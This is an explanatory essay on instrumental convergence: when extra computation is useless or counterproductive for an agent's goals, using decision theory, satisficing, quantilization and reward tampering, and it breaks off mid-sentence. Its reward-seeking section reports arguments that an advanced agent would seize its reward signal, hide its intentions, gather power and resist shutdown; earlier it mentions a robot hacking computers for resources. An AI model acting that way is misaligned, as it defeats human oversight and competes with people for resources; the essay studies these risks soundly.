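# Final goals for which more computation is useless or counterproductive

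## The claim that more computation serves almost any goal, and a test for exceptions

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with widely different aims have reason to pursue the same means. The means usually listed include survival, money, raw materials and computing power. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have relied on the thesis since the late 2000s because it would let them predict some of what a very capable system would do without knowing its aim. Computing power looks like one of the less doubtful entries on the list, since any agent has to work out how to achieve its goal, and more computation lets it do so faster or better. Yet some goals seem to leave an agent with no use for extra computation, and a few seem to give it a reason to avoid having any. Determining which goals actually do this requires a few terms from decision theory.

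### Goals, utilities and expected utility

An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to achieve a final goal. If someone saves money in order to travel, saving is an instrumental goal, and travel is a final goal unless it is a means to something further. Here, an agent wants an outcome if it picks the actions that it expects to bring the outcome about, whether or not it feels anything.

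A utility function represents an agent's final goals by giving each possible outcome a number, which is higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Since agents rarely know what their actions will lead to, they also need a way to compare gambles. The standard way is by expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. A ticket with a one in four chance of an outcome worth 8, and otherwise worth nothing, has an expected utility of 2. An expected-utility maximiser picks the option with the highest expected utility. Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that assuming an agent maximises expected utility is an assumption about how competently it pursues its goals and doesn't limit what those goals are.

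Whether advanced AI systems would behave like this is disputed. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk from the year before, argued that they would have to. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, wasting time and energy. A self-improving system would have a reason to remove such flaws from itself. Tarsney doubts that arguments of this kind succeed. The framework is useful either way, because it lets us work out what an agent should do to pursue a given goal well.

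An "outcome" has to include facts about the agent itself, such as what it did, what it knows and what machinery it has. If outcomes covered only the world outside the agent, no utility function could represent exceptions such as the goal of remaining ignorant of something.

### What Omohundro and Bostrom claimed

The early statement that most later writers cite is *The Basic AI Drives*, by the computer scientist Omohundro (2007). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These include drives to acquire resources and to use them efficiently. His running example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. In his conference talk, he listed the resources as space, time, free energy and matter. Omohundro (2013) mentioned computation explicitly in *Rational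 agents have universal drives*, where he wrote that "most goals require physical and computational resources". The chess robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, so it will try to get more, if necessary by breaking into other people's computers.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the thesis the form that most people now discuss. Bostrom proposed that some instrumental goals are convergent, meaning that achieving them would raise the chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He also objected to the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that willpower might resist. For example, most people file tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do so.

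These qualifiers allow different exceptions. Omohundro's "unless explicitly counteracted" suggests that someone has to write the exception in, for instance by adding a term to the utility function that counts against grabbing resources. That covers a goal that forbids computing, but not obviously one that contains no such clause and runs out of things for a computer to do. Bostrom's wording allows for both, and it specifies a range of goals and a range of situations. An agent can fail to want more computation because its goal is outside the first range or because its situation is outside the second, and people who trade counterexamples to the thesis do not always notice which kind they have found. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini 2024), a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, gives an example of the first kind: resources are less helpful for the goal of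 doing nothing. It cites such cases as the reason people state the thesis for a "wide variety" of goals and not for all of them.

One of Bostrom's cases shows how far he thought the first range extends. He argued that even a superintelligence whose final goal concerns only a small volume of space, such as its home planet, would have reason to harvest resources from the rest of the cosmos. It could use them to build defences, and to build computers that would calculate better ways of using what lies inside the volume. With mature technology, acquiring more would keep getting easier, so continuing could be worthwhile even if the benefits declined steeply. The argument applies even to modest final goals, as long as the extra computers could find some further improvement, however slight.

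In this argument, computation is a resource made up of processors, memory, and the energy and time to run them. Bostrom treated it separately from cognitive enhancement, by which he meant improvements in an agent's rationality and intelligence. The two often go together, but each can occur without the other. The chess robot could rewrite its search algorithm and play better on the same hardware. An agent could also double its hardware and use the extra capacity only to store backups, which would not make it more intelligent. Some objections therefore apply to only one of the two. Bales and colleagues report an argument by the legal scholar Peter Salib that an AI system might avoid improving itself because it could be unable to control the goals of its improved successor. This gives the system a reason to be wary of building a new mind, but much less reason to refuse more processors for the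 mind it already has.

Agents also use computation in two ways. Mostly they use it to decide what to do, by searching for plans, comparing them and checking them. But sometimes they want the computation itself. An agent whose final goal is to calculate decimals of pi needs processors to do the calculating, and Bostrom mentions that a superintelligence might also use spare hardware to simulate lives and civilisations. A goal that leaves an agent nothing to decide could therefore still require a lot of computation.

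### What extra computation is worth

The value of computation is the best expected utility an agent can reach with some extra computation, minus the best it can reach without it. This is a gross figure because it doesn't subtract the cost of the computation. Researchers who design reasoning systems more often use a net figure. *Learning to select computations* (2017) restates Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's definition, in which the value of a computation is the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of the computing, and an agent should stop thinking and act once no further computation has positive value. The same principle appears in current work on AI agents that operate computer interfaces, where *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) concludes from it that performing more computation is "not an objective in itself". The net figure is right for engineering but less suitable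 for asking what a goal implies, because it mixes facts about the goal with facts about costs, such as the price of electricity.

Suppose an agent must choose between two options. Option A gives a utility of 0.6 for certain. Option B gives either 1 or 0, with equal chance, and a computation would reveal which. Without the computation, the agent chooses A, because B's expected utility is only 0.5. With it, the agent chooses B if B gives 1 and A if B gives 0. Its expected utility is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, which is 0.2 higher than without the computation.

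If B could instead yield at most 0.5, the agent might still learn something from the computation, but no result would lead it to give up A. It gets 0.6 with or without the computation, so the computation's value is zero.

A computation is worth less as it becomes less reliable, and its value can reach zero while it still carries some information. With the original payoffs, if the computation gives the right answer with probability *q*, B has an expected payoff of *q* after a favourable answer, so the agent switches to B only if *q* is above 0.6. The computation is worth 0.15 when *q* is 0.9, and nothing when *q* is 0.6 or below. Yet two computations that are each right 60 per cent of the time, with independent errors, are together worth 0.024, because when both favour B the chance that B pays 1 rises to about 69 per cent. So an agent cannot conclude that computation is useless to it just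 because the next step is. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that "myopic" methods, which judge computations by their immediate benefit, work well in practice, but they would get this case wrong.

None of these values is negative, because free information never has negative value for an ideal agent. The result is usually named after the statistician I. J. Good, who published a short proof in 1967, but Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the argument to a neglected paper that Hosiasson published in 1931 and to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

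The proof takes three steps. First, consider the option that looks best before the computation, and the plan of taking that option whatever the result turns out to be. Averaged over the possible results, this plan has exactly the expected utility that the option has now. Second, for each possible result, compare the plan with taking whichever option looks best given that result. The second policy does at least as well in every case, since the old favourite is still among the options. Third, something that is at least as good in every case is at least as good on average. Write *P(r)* for the probability of result *r*, and *EU(a | r)* for the expected utility of option *a* given that result:

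$$\sum_r P(r)\,\max_a EU(a\mid r)\;\;\geq\;\;\max_a \sum_r P(r)\,EU(a\mid r)$$

The left side is what the agent can expect if it computes before choosing, and the right side is what it can expect if it chooses straight away. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to setting taxes. If a government wants the highest total income, giving each of the fifty American states the tax regime that suits it best cannot do worse than imposing a single regime on all of them.

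The guarantee is about averages, so a particular result can still mislead. In *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, Pettigrew (2024) describes someone deciding whether to go out when sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, an average of 7, so this person would stay in. They then learn that it is not raining. Going out now averages 10, so they go, but if the day is windy they get 6 instead of the 8 they would have got by staying in. Finding out whether it is raining is still worthwhile in advance, because it raises expected utility from 8 to about 9.3.

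Good had observation in mind, so his result applies slightly awkwardly to computation. A perfectly rational agent would already know everything that follows from what it knows, so it could learn nothing by calculating. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* explains that such agents do not exist outside trivial environments, because choosing an action takes computation and computation takes time. A program that finds the right chess move by exhaustive calculation may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long. A real agent does not know the result of a long calculation until it finishes, much as it does not know the weather until it looks outside. The theorem carries over if the agent has sensible probabilities for the results of its calculations and revises its other beliefs correctly when they finish, though real systems meet that condition only roughly.

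An agent that gets a spare computer without giving anything up can leave it switched off and be no worse off than before.

### Where the guarantee fails

Both arguments assume that the agent can act as if it had never received the extra computation. Bostrom identified their weak points in a footnote, where he wrote that the standard model assumes that knowledge has no final value (the agent wants it only as a means) and that other agents cannot see into this one. Either assumption can fail, and extra computation can then leave the agent worse off.

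The second assumption can fail when rivals change their behavior because an agent has more information. When two drivers approach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends, one who knows that the other is watching and will react sensibly can drive onto the bridge and make the other wait. A driver whom everyone knew to be unable to see would be harder to exploit in this way. In *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014), Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues explain that where moving first is an advantage, seeing the first move hurts the player who moves second. They also prove that, apart from special cases, every game can be altered slightly so that a player has more information and does worse. Extra computing power can hurt an agent in the same way if rivals know about it and can predict what the agent will do with it. The harm comes entirely from the rivals' reaction, so if the agent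 could get the same information in secret, they would behave as before and Good's argument would apply again.

The assumption that knowledge has no final value fails differently. An agent's final goal might be not to know some fact (an example Bostrom mentions), not to run certain calculations, or not to own more than a certain amount of hardware. Such an agent cannot simply ignore what it has received, because its utility function ranks outcomes partly by what the agent knows, runs or owns.

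It matters whether the goal penalizes running the computation or merely having the machine. In the choice between options A and B, suppose the agent's utility function subtracts 0.3 if it runs the computation. Running it then yields 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, which is worse than the 0.6 the agent gets by taking A at once, so it leaves the machine idle and loses nothing by having it. If the function instead subtracts 0.3 for having the machine, the agent gets 0.5 if it uses the machine and 0.3 if it does not. The value of the extra computation is then −0.1, and the agent would accept a small loss to be rid of the machine. If the penalty for having the machine is only 0.1, the agent gets 0.7 by using it, so it does better with more computation even though its goal counts having it as bad in itself.

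None of this contradicts Good's theorem. Ahmed and Salow stress that "free" in the theorem excludes anything the agent disvalues. An agent whose goal penalises computing disvalues computing, so the theorem does not apply to it, and cheaper hardware would not change that.

Philosophers and economists have found other ways for the guarantee to fail. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, list the conditions it needs: the agent's choice must not alter how likely the states of the world are, its plans must be consistent over time, and its probabilities must satisfy some technical requirements. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) considers agents that use ranges of probability instead of single numbers and judge an option by its worst case within the range. Free information can harm these agents if they must act on it, but not if they may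 adopt a policy of ignoring it.

The most striking counterexample, developed by Ahmed and Salow, is an unmarked clock with one hand and sixty possible positions. Someone who glances at it can tell where the hand is only to within one position either way. If it points to 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open, and two of those three are even. The glance therefore supports "even" whenever the truth is odd, and "odd" whenever the truth is even. Suppose this person is offered a bet on each, at 60 cents for a prize of a dollar. Without looking, they would sensibly decline both, but after looking they will always buy the one that loses. The example is contentious because it requires that people can receive evidence without being able to tell exactly what it is. A reasoning system with shortcuts that misled it in a similarly regular way would be better off not running them. But that would be a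 fault in how the system thinks, and it would affect a system that collects stamps as much as one that calculates pi.

Of all these failures, then, only one has its source in what the agent ultimately wants.

### Telling the goal apart from the circumstances

An agent may turn down extra computation for three reasons. The computation may be useless, meaning it would have no value for the agent's goal even if getting it took no resources. It may be counterproductive, meaning that having or using it lowers the agent's expected utility because of the goal's own content. Or getting it may take more resources than it is worth in the circumstances. Only the first two reasons are exceptions that come from the goal. In the third case, the agent still has a reason to want computation and will get it once doing so takes few enough resources.

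Two thought experiments can show why an agent is reluctant to acquire more computation. In the first, the agent receives the computation without using any resources or facing any danger, no rival knows about it, and it arrives on the earliest date the agent could really have had it. If the agent's best expected utility goes up, then the resources required or the danger explained its reluctance. If not, the second experiment keeps the agent's surroundings the same but replaces its goal with an open-ended one, for which more is always better. If the new agent gains from the computation, the original goal explains why the first agent did not; otherwise, the surroundings explain it.

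Variations on the two options illustrate each verdict. Payoffs are now in units of some good, and in the first three rows the agent wants as many units as possible.

| Situation | Best expected utility without the computation | Best with it, before any price | Value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pays 0.6; B pays 1 or 0; the computation is free | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Useful |
| The same, but the computation costs 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Not worth its price |
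| B can pay at most 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | No use in these circumstances |
| Original payoffs; the goal is to have at least 0.5 units, and success counts as 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Useless for this goal |
| Original payoffs; the goal subtracts 0.3 for having the extra computer | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | Counterproductive |

The third and fourth rows both show zero, but for different reasons. In the third row, the agent wants as much of the good as possible but gains nothing because B is poor. Changing its attitude to the good would not help unless it stopped preferring more to less. In the fourth row, B is as rich as ever, but the agent gets all it wants from A. An open-ended agent in its place would gain 0.2.

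Bostrom's own examples divide along the same lines. He observed that an agent that can consult trustworthy experts may gain little from being clever or well informed itself, and so may not care about being either. Such an agent could have any goal, including making as many paperclips as possible. The adviser is doing the thinking, and without one the agent would want more computation of its own. His other example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself there for life, and then digests part of its own brain. The animal no longer has to find its way anywhere, and brain tissue takes a lot of energy to maintain.

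Bostrom also listed reasons why a superintelligence without serious rivals might choose not to develop some technology, and the list is a good trial of the test if one reads "computing power" for "technology". The agent might worry that the new capability would threaten its internal stability, or it might have bound itself by an earlier commitment, and both of these reasons are circumstances. It might instead have a final value that requires it to abstain, which makes the capability counterproductive. If it foresees no use for the capability, one has to swap the goal to find out why. Bostrom listed a very high discount rate, which gives later results much less weight than earlier ones, under cost, but it fits better with the goal. How long a computer takes to build is a fact about the world, but how much the wait matters depends on what the agent wants, which is why the gift in the thought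 experiment still arrives no sooner than it could have.

The claim that more computation is useless for a goal is much easier to refute than the claim that it is counterproductive, because "useless" means that its value is exactly zero. By Pettigrew's statement of the theorem, free information has strictly positive value if the agent gives any probability to a result that would make its present choice look mistaken. Bostrom relied on this when he argued that even an agent that wanted just 32 paperclips, and had made them, could go on using resources to check. The value of such a check may be tiny. If the agent's present choice has a one-in-a-million chance of being a mistake, and correcting the mistake would gain it 1 unit of utility, a perfect and free check is worth 0.000001 units. The agent has a reason to accept a free check, but not one that uses resources worth more than that to it.

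## Goals that are already met or can be fully met

An agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips seems to have nothing left to compute once the paperclips exist. Bostrom replies that the agent could keep checking its work, which is the standard objection to exceptions of this type. The strength of this objection depends on the goal, because the various goals people call "limited" or "easily satisfied" give an agent different reasons to compute.

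### Indifferent, finished, achievable and bounded goals

If an agent is indifferent between all outcomes, every option has the same expected utility whatever the agent knows, so extra computation is useless to it in the strict sense. But it has no reason to refuse computation either. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models a universe made up of separate regions. It proves that if an agent does not care about a region and can take resources from it at no lasting cost, then at least one of the agent's optimal strategies takes them. To prove that every optimal strategy takes them, the paper has to assume that the resources make a strictly better outcome possible, and no outcome is better for an agent that is indifferent between them all. Such an agent might fill the solar system with computers or do nothing, depending on how its designers programmed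 it to break ties.

A goal can also be already met. Suppose an agent's only goal is that Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in 1969. Computation is useless to this agent because it cannot change the past. If the agent is unsure whether the landing happened, a computer might help it go through the evidence, but no result would give it anything to do. The goal that the Earth has a moon is also met, but something could destroy the Moon in the future, so an agent with that goal might want computers to track possible threats.

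Making 32 paperclips is a satiable goal, since no outcome is better than success. But until the agent succeeds, it may need to plan, find wire and design a machine, and it can have as much use for computation as an agent that wants paperclips without limit. A toy example by Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrates when an agent stops needing more resources. Their agent wants to set bits to 1, and it gets the energy to set each bit by burning another, which permanently scrambles the burned bit. They show that the agent will burn nearly every bit in a region it does not care about, provided that enough bits elsewhere still need setting. By the same rules, if only three bits elsewhere need setting, it has to burn only three, and burning the rest would gain it nothing.

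Finally, a utility function may be bounded without being satiable. In the discussion below Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), one commenter gives the example of an agent whose utility is n/(n + 1), where n is the number of paperclips. With 32 paperclips its utility is about 0.9697, and with 33 it is about 0.9706. Each additional paperclip raises utility, which never reaches 1, so a computation that would help to make one more is never useless. The bound does affect the agent's attitude to risk. It would not exchange its 32 paperclips for a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of a trillion and a 10 per cent chance of none, because the gamble's expected utility is slightly less than 0.9.

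### How long an agent would keep checking

The checking argument is about what an agent does after it has done the work for a goal that can be fully met. Bostrom accepted that the benefits of repeated tests would fall steeply. But he claimed that an expected-utility maximiser would keep testing, and keep acquiring resources for the tests, as long as no other action had a higher expected utility.

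Suppose success is worth 1 unit of utility and failure 0. After building the paperclips, the agent gives a probability of 1 per cent to having made an error. Each check halves this residual doubt, because the agent finds and repairs half of the errors that might remain, and each check costs one millionth of a unit. The gain from check number *n* is then

$$\frac{0.01}{2^n}$$

and the agent should run the check if the gain is above 0.000001.

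| Checks already made | Remaining chance of error | Gain from one more check | Worth its cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 6 | 1 in 6,400 | 0.000078 | Yes |
| 12 | 1 in 409,600 | 0.00000122 | Yes |
| 13 | 1 in 819,200 | 0.00000061 | No |

The agent stops after 13 checks. Reducing the amount it gives up for each check does not change this much, since the number of checks grows only with the logarithm of the reduction. If the agent gave up a billionth as much per check, it would make 43. To keep it checking for ever, the amount would have to fall by about half with each check, to less than about 10<sup>−303</sup> units by the thousandth. If the agent gave up nothing, however, it would never stop, because half of a positive number is still positive.

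Computation therefore does not become useless for this goal under the strict definition. The fourteenth check still has a gross value of 0.00000061, and the agent skips it only because the resources it would use are worth more than that.

### What endless checking requires

An agent that wants only 32 paperclips gives no weight to electricity, money or time, so using them up is not a loss in itself. A check is counterproductive only if it lowers the chance of having the paperclips. A loss of one millionth of a unit means a one-in-a-million chance that the checking itself spoils the result, perhaps because a robot arm bends a paperclip while measuring it. This supports Bostrom's argument, because a wish to save resources will not restrain such an agent. But because any risk to the paperclips counts as a loss, a check with exactly zero loss is hard to find, especially once the checks require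 more hardware than the agent already has. Another commenter on Armstrong's post notes that an agent with modest aims might avoid taking over the world because the attempt would provoke opposition. If the agent is already 99.9999 per cent sure of success, even a very small chance of provoking someone outweighs anything that further checking could gain. This risk is smaller for a superintelligence without rivals, which is the case Bostrom mainly had in mind.

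The argument also requires an agent that maximises exactly, whereas a real program stores probabilities to a limited precision. If it stores its probability of success as an ordinary 64-bit number, then after the remaining doubt has halved 48 times, the stored value rounds to exactly 1. Checking again and stopping then score the same, so the program's tie-breaking rule decides. This limit depends on how the program is written, though, and one that stored the probability of failure instead would continue to register improvements for far longer.

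Some doubts can't be removed by more checking. If a camera misreads the length of every paperclip in the same way, a second look through it will repeat the error, and faster analysis of the same pictures won't help once the agent has extracted everything they contain. The agent would need a different instrument, so it would need better sensors more than faster processors. Bostrom mentions elsewhere in the paper that a superintelligence might assign a significant probability to living in a computer simulation. If the agent wants physical paperclips, that doubt could be much larger than one in a million, and the agent may have no test that would reduce it.

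Other resources can also substitute for computation. Suppose that each paperclip independently has a 1 per cent chance of being faulty. The chance that at least one of 32 is faulty is about 27 per cent. If the goal is to have at least 32 good ones, the agent can make ten spares, which cuts the chance of falling short to about 3 in 10 trillion without any testing. If the goal is to have exactly 32, extra good paperclips would violate it, so the agent has to inspect them. Two goals that sound nearly the same can therefore require quite different amounts of computation.

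### The Riemann hypothesis as a task that ends

An older example has the same structure. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis might consume the Earth to build supercomputers to search for a proof more efficiently. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite the story from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The hypothesis is about where a mathematical function called the zeta function equals zero. Proving it is a satiable goal, because one correct proof is enough.

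However, an agent with a satiable goal can seek as much computation as one with an open-ended goal until it achieves that goal. For example, nobody knows in advance how long the shortest proof of an open conjecture is, and if the conjecture is false, a machine whose goal is to prove it will never succeed. Unless the machine can establish that its goal is impossible, it could keep seeking more computation indefinitely.

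This search is now over. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that its AI system Claude had tried and failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, though an unreleased version improved a known result about how many of the zeros obey it. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved the hypothesis with Claude's help (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). The proof is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step.

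Mathematicians then checked the proof repeatedly, roughly as Bostrom's agent checks its paperclips. Dozens of people compiled it, and several ran separate programs to check it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists one checker that took just under 28 minutes on 80 processor threads and another that took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), third parties contributed independent checkers in different programming languages. This variety matters because running a single checker a hundred times would repeat any flaw it had. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, but that guarantee assumes standard set theory, and running them again doesn't test that assumption.

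A day after the announcement, the communities declared full confidence in the result. Their willingness to stop there is not evidence that a machine with no other aim would also stop, because mathematicians have other things to do. But the episode gives some idea of how much computation is needed, since each of these two checks took less than half an hour on one large computer. Once Minsky's machine had the proof, it would have had no obvious use for a planet's worth of hardware.

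### Guarding what the agent has achieved

If an agent meets its goal and later loses what it achieved, the loss matters only if the goal concerns a lasting state rather than an event. An agent that wants to have made 32 paperclips has still succeeded if they rust, but one that wants 32 paperclips to exist from now on has a reason to protect them. Bostrom lists backup systems and perimeter defences among the uses of extra resources.

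Guarding can create a much larger demand than checking. Suppose the agent wants its paperclips to last for 1,000 years, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that something destroys them. The probability that they survive the whole period is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37 per cent. Halving the yearly risk raises this to about 61 per cent, a gain of 0.24, which is nearly fifty times the gain from the most valuable check in the table. Halving the risk again raises the probability to about 78 per cent. If the goal has no end date, any constant yearly risk, however small, makes eventual loss certain. To have any chance of complete success, the agent must keep reducing the risk fast enough that all the future risks add up to a finite total.

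The objections to endless checking are weaker here, because the gains are too large to be lost in rounding and could justify using substantial resources. But much of a paperclip's protection comes from things other than computation, such as distance, spare copies and a dry box. An agent would want computers mainly to counter threats that it has to predict or outwit, and acquiring them could create such threats. In a world with other powerful agents, 32 paperclips are probably safer in a drawer than inside a large defence network that alarms those agents.

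Computation becomes entirely useless after an agent achieves a satiable goal only if the agent cannot lose what it has gained and either is certain that it succeeded or has no way to correct a failure. Goals about past events meet both conditions. Most goals that people would think of giving to a machine do not, although the agent may then need only some simple checks and basic protection against loss.

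### Stopping at good enough

An agent can also stop early because of how it chooses plans. Benson-Tilsen and Soares credit Herbert Simon with perhaps the first proposal for such an agent, in 1956. Simon's agents "satisfice", meaning they carry out any plan whose expected utility passes a threshold instead of looking for the best plan. Satisficing is a decision rule, and an agent can apply it to any goal, including an open-ended one.

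It is easy to confuse a satisficer with a maximiser that has a satiable goal. Armstrong's example is an agent that values each paperclip equally and has a target of 9. A plan with a 90 per cent chance of ten paperclips, and otherwise none, yields 9 on average, so the satisficer accepts it and stops. Now take a maximiser that wants nine paperclips and gains nothing from a tenth. The same plan gives it only 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 out of a possible 9, so it still has a reason to improve its chances. If *N* is the number of paperclips, a commenter expresses the difference by contrasting two quantities:

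$$\min(E[N],\,9)\qquad\text{and}\qquad E[\min(N,\,9)]$$

The satisficer in effect judges a plan by the quantity on the left and the maximiser by the one on the right, so they can disagree greatly. For example, a plan with a 10<sup>−100</sup> chance of producing 10<sup>101</sup> paperclips has an average yield of 10, which is good enough for the satisficer, but the maximiser with the capped goal considers it almost worthless.

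Satisficing is an answer to the checking argument, since a satisficer does not look for improvements once it has an acceptable plan. But it does not make computation useless for the agent's goal. More computation could still raise the expected number of paperclips, even though the satisficer's decision rule does not make it pursue the increase.

Armstrong argued that this restraint may not last. The presence of an agent that maximises some utility *U* leads to at least as much expected utility as the presence of an otherwise identical agent that satisfices it, because the maximiser always picks the option with the highest expected utility and the satisficer sometimes picks another:

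$$E[U\mid \text{a maximiser of } U \text{ exists}]\;\geq\; E[U\mid \text{a satisficer of } U \text{ exists}]$$

Unless others penalise agents for being maximisers, a satisficer with a complicated plan for reaching its threshold can also get there by turning itself into a maximiser and leaving the plan to its new self. For a system that can rewrite its own code, this may well be easier.

Several commenters objected that a satisficer whose present plan is already good enough has no reason to change. Armstrong replied that an agent might miss its threshold if it stayed a satisficer but would reach it if it became a maximiser. One reader gave an example. Sally, whose threshold is 9 paperclips, enters a game show and tosses a coin. If she loses, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she gets 10 if she refuses. As a satisficer she will accept the 9, so her expected number is 8.5,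 which is below her threshold. As a maximiser she would refuse the 9 to get 10, so she would expect 9. She can therefore reach her threshold only by changing how she decides. Armstrong accepted the example and concluded that a satisficer which chose a whole strategy at the start would have to act like a maximiser in this game without rewriting itself.

In most situations, though, many plans pass the threshold, and the rule does not determine which one the satisficer picks. The satisficer may therefore become a maximiser, but need not. But the rule doesn't exclude dangerous plans. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that building a powerful agent to pursue the goal is a sure way to satisfice. The satisficer might then stop acting while that agent goes on acquiring hardware.

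One possible fix is to require that the agent's expected utility never fall below the threshold again. An objection in the discussion under Armstrong's post is that once the agent has reached the threshold, only bad news can lower its estimate, so it will blind itself or switch itself off. More computation would be a hazard for an agent with this rule.

Jessica Taylor, whose work Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention under the heading of "limited optimization", proposed a rule that resolves the ties. Her "quantilizer" starts from a base distribution γ, which gives the probability of each action under some source that its designers consider fairly safe, such as a human doing the same job. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, keeping their relative probabilities. Apart from an adjustment for an action that straddles the cut-off, the probability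 that it takes action *a* is

$$Q(a)=\begin{cases}\gamma(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the top fraction } q\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

When *q* is 0.01, the quantilizer chooses from the best 1 per cent of the actions the human might take. As *q* shrinks towards zero, it approaches an agent that always takes the best of those actions.

A quantilizer's chance of acquiring computation is limited because no action is more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If a human would seize control of a data centre once in a million attempts at the task, a quantilizer with *q* at 0.01 will do so at most once in ten thousand. If the human would rent extra servers in 5 per cent of attempts, the upper limit is 500 per cent, so the rule does not constrain renting. The rule restricts extreme acquisition only to the extent that the base distribution makes it rare,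 and it allows ordinary acquisition. Like satisficing, quantilization restricts how the agent chooses, and the goal itself can still be open-ended.

### An agent that wants only its reward

In reinforcement learning, a system receives a numerical reward for its actions, and training adjusts the system to earn higher rewards. An agent whose only final goal was a high reward might seem the easiest to satisfy. If the reward runs from 0 to 1, the agent could take over the device that sends it and fix the value at 1, which researchers call wireheading. The agent would then seem to have nothing left to compute.

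Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would have an incentive to interfere with its reward even if its designers meant the reward only as a message about something else. Suppose the designers send a 1 whenever a room is tidy. The agent's experience fits equally well with the hypothesis that it should keep the room tidy and the hypothesis that it should make the 1 arrive. The agent can't rule out the second hypothesis by experiment, because if it sends itself a 1, a 1 arrives.

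The University of Oxford's summary of the paper says that, even with full reward, such an agent would compete with people for energy and win, leaving us none for such things as growing food. It would have the same reasons as an agent guarding paperclips, and also a reason to extend its control of the reward signal. An agent of the usual design seeks a high total reward over time, and that total can keep growing even if reward is limited to 1 a day. If the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of losing control of the signal for good, it can expect about 1,000 days of full reward, and halving the risk doubles that figure.

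People threaten the agent's reward signal because they might switch the agent off. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) infers that the agent would avoid tampering until people could no longer stop it, and that it would meanwhile hide its intentions and gather enough power to keep its reward at the maximum indefinitely.

These conclusions do not apply to every agent that seeks reward. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen says that the argument rests on six assumptions and concerns an agent that plans over the long term in an unknown environment. An agent that wanted only to have received the maximum reward once would have nothing left to do afterward except check that it had received it. Whether training with rewards produces agents that want reward at all is a separate question.

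For an agent that does meet the assumptions, the argument for acquiring resources is fairly strong, since even small reductions in risk can add a great deal of reward over a long enough future. The argument is weaker for computation in particular. An agent trying to keep control of a signal that people are trying to take back has to anticipate what they will do, and more computing power would help with that, but a second generator would be more useful against a failing power supply.

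## Goals with a deadline or a steep preference for the near future

An agent has a reason to protect its reward signal for the next thousand days only if it gives some weight to what happens on those days. Many goals give the distant future little weight or none. Extra computation usually takes time to acquire and more time to become useful, so the benefits may come too late to matter to an agent with such a goal.

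### Discounts and deadlines

In exponential discounting, an agent multiplies the value of an outcome by a discount factor, written γ, once for every period until the outcome arrives. The factor is a number between 0 and 1. If it is 0.9 a day, a paperclip tomorrow is worth 0.9 of a paperclip today, and a paperclip in ten days is worth 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.35. An agent that gets one paperclip a day for ever, starting today, values the whole series at

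$$1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\gamma^3+\dots=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

This total is the agent's effective horizon. It is 10 days when γ is 0.9 and 100 days when γ is 0.99. Days beyond the horizon still count, and when γ is 0.9 they contribute 35 per cent of the total.

With a hard deadline, outcomes up to the deadline count in full and later ones count for nothing. The difference from steep discounting matters when the later gains are very large. Suppose an agent with an open-ended goal discounts by 0.9 a day and could turn the whole Earth into paperclips in a year. The Earth would make about 6 × 10<sup>27</sup> paperclips of one gram each. A year's discounting multiplies their value by about 2 × 10<sup>−17</sup>, so the project is worth more than 100 billion paperclips today. Its present value would fall below one paperclip only if the project took more than about 600 days. If the agent had a one-month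 deadline instead, the project would be worth nothing to it.

A discount alone never makes computation strictly useless. A free computer that arrives in ten years may have a tiny present value, but that value is still above zero. A deadline can reduce the value to exactly zero if the agent could not have got the computer in time to use it.

### When a purchase pays for itself

Suppose computation costs an agent *K* units of utility now and returns *G* units after *L* periods. From today's point of view the return is worth only γ<sup>L</sup> × *G*, so the agent should buy only if

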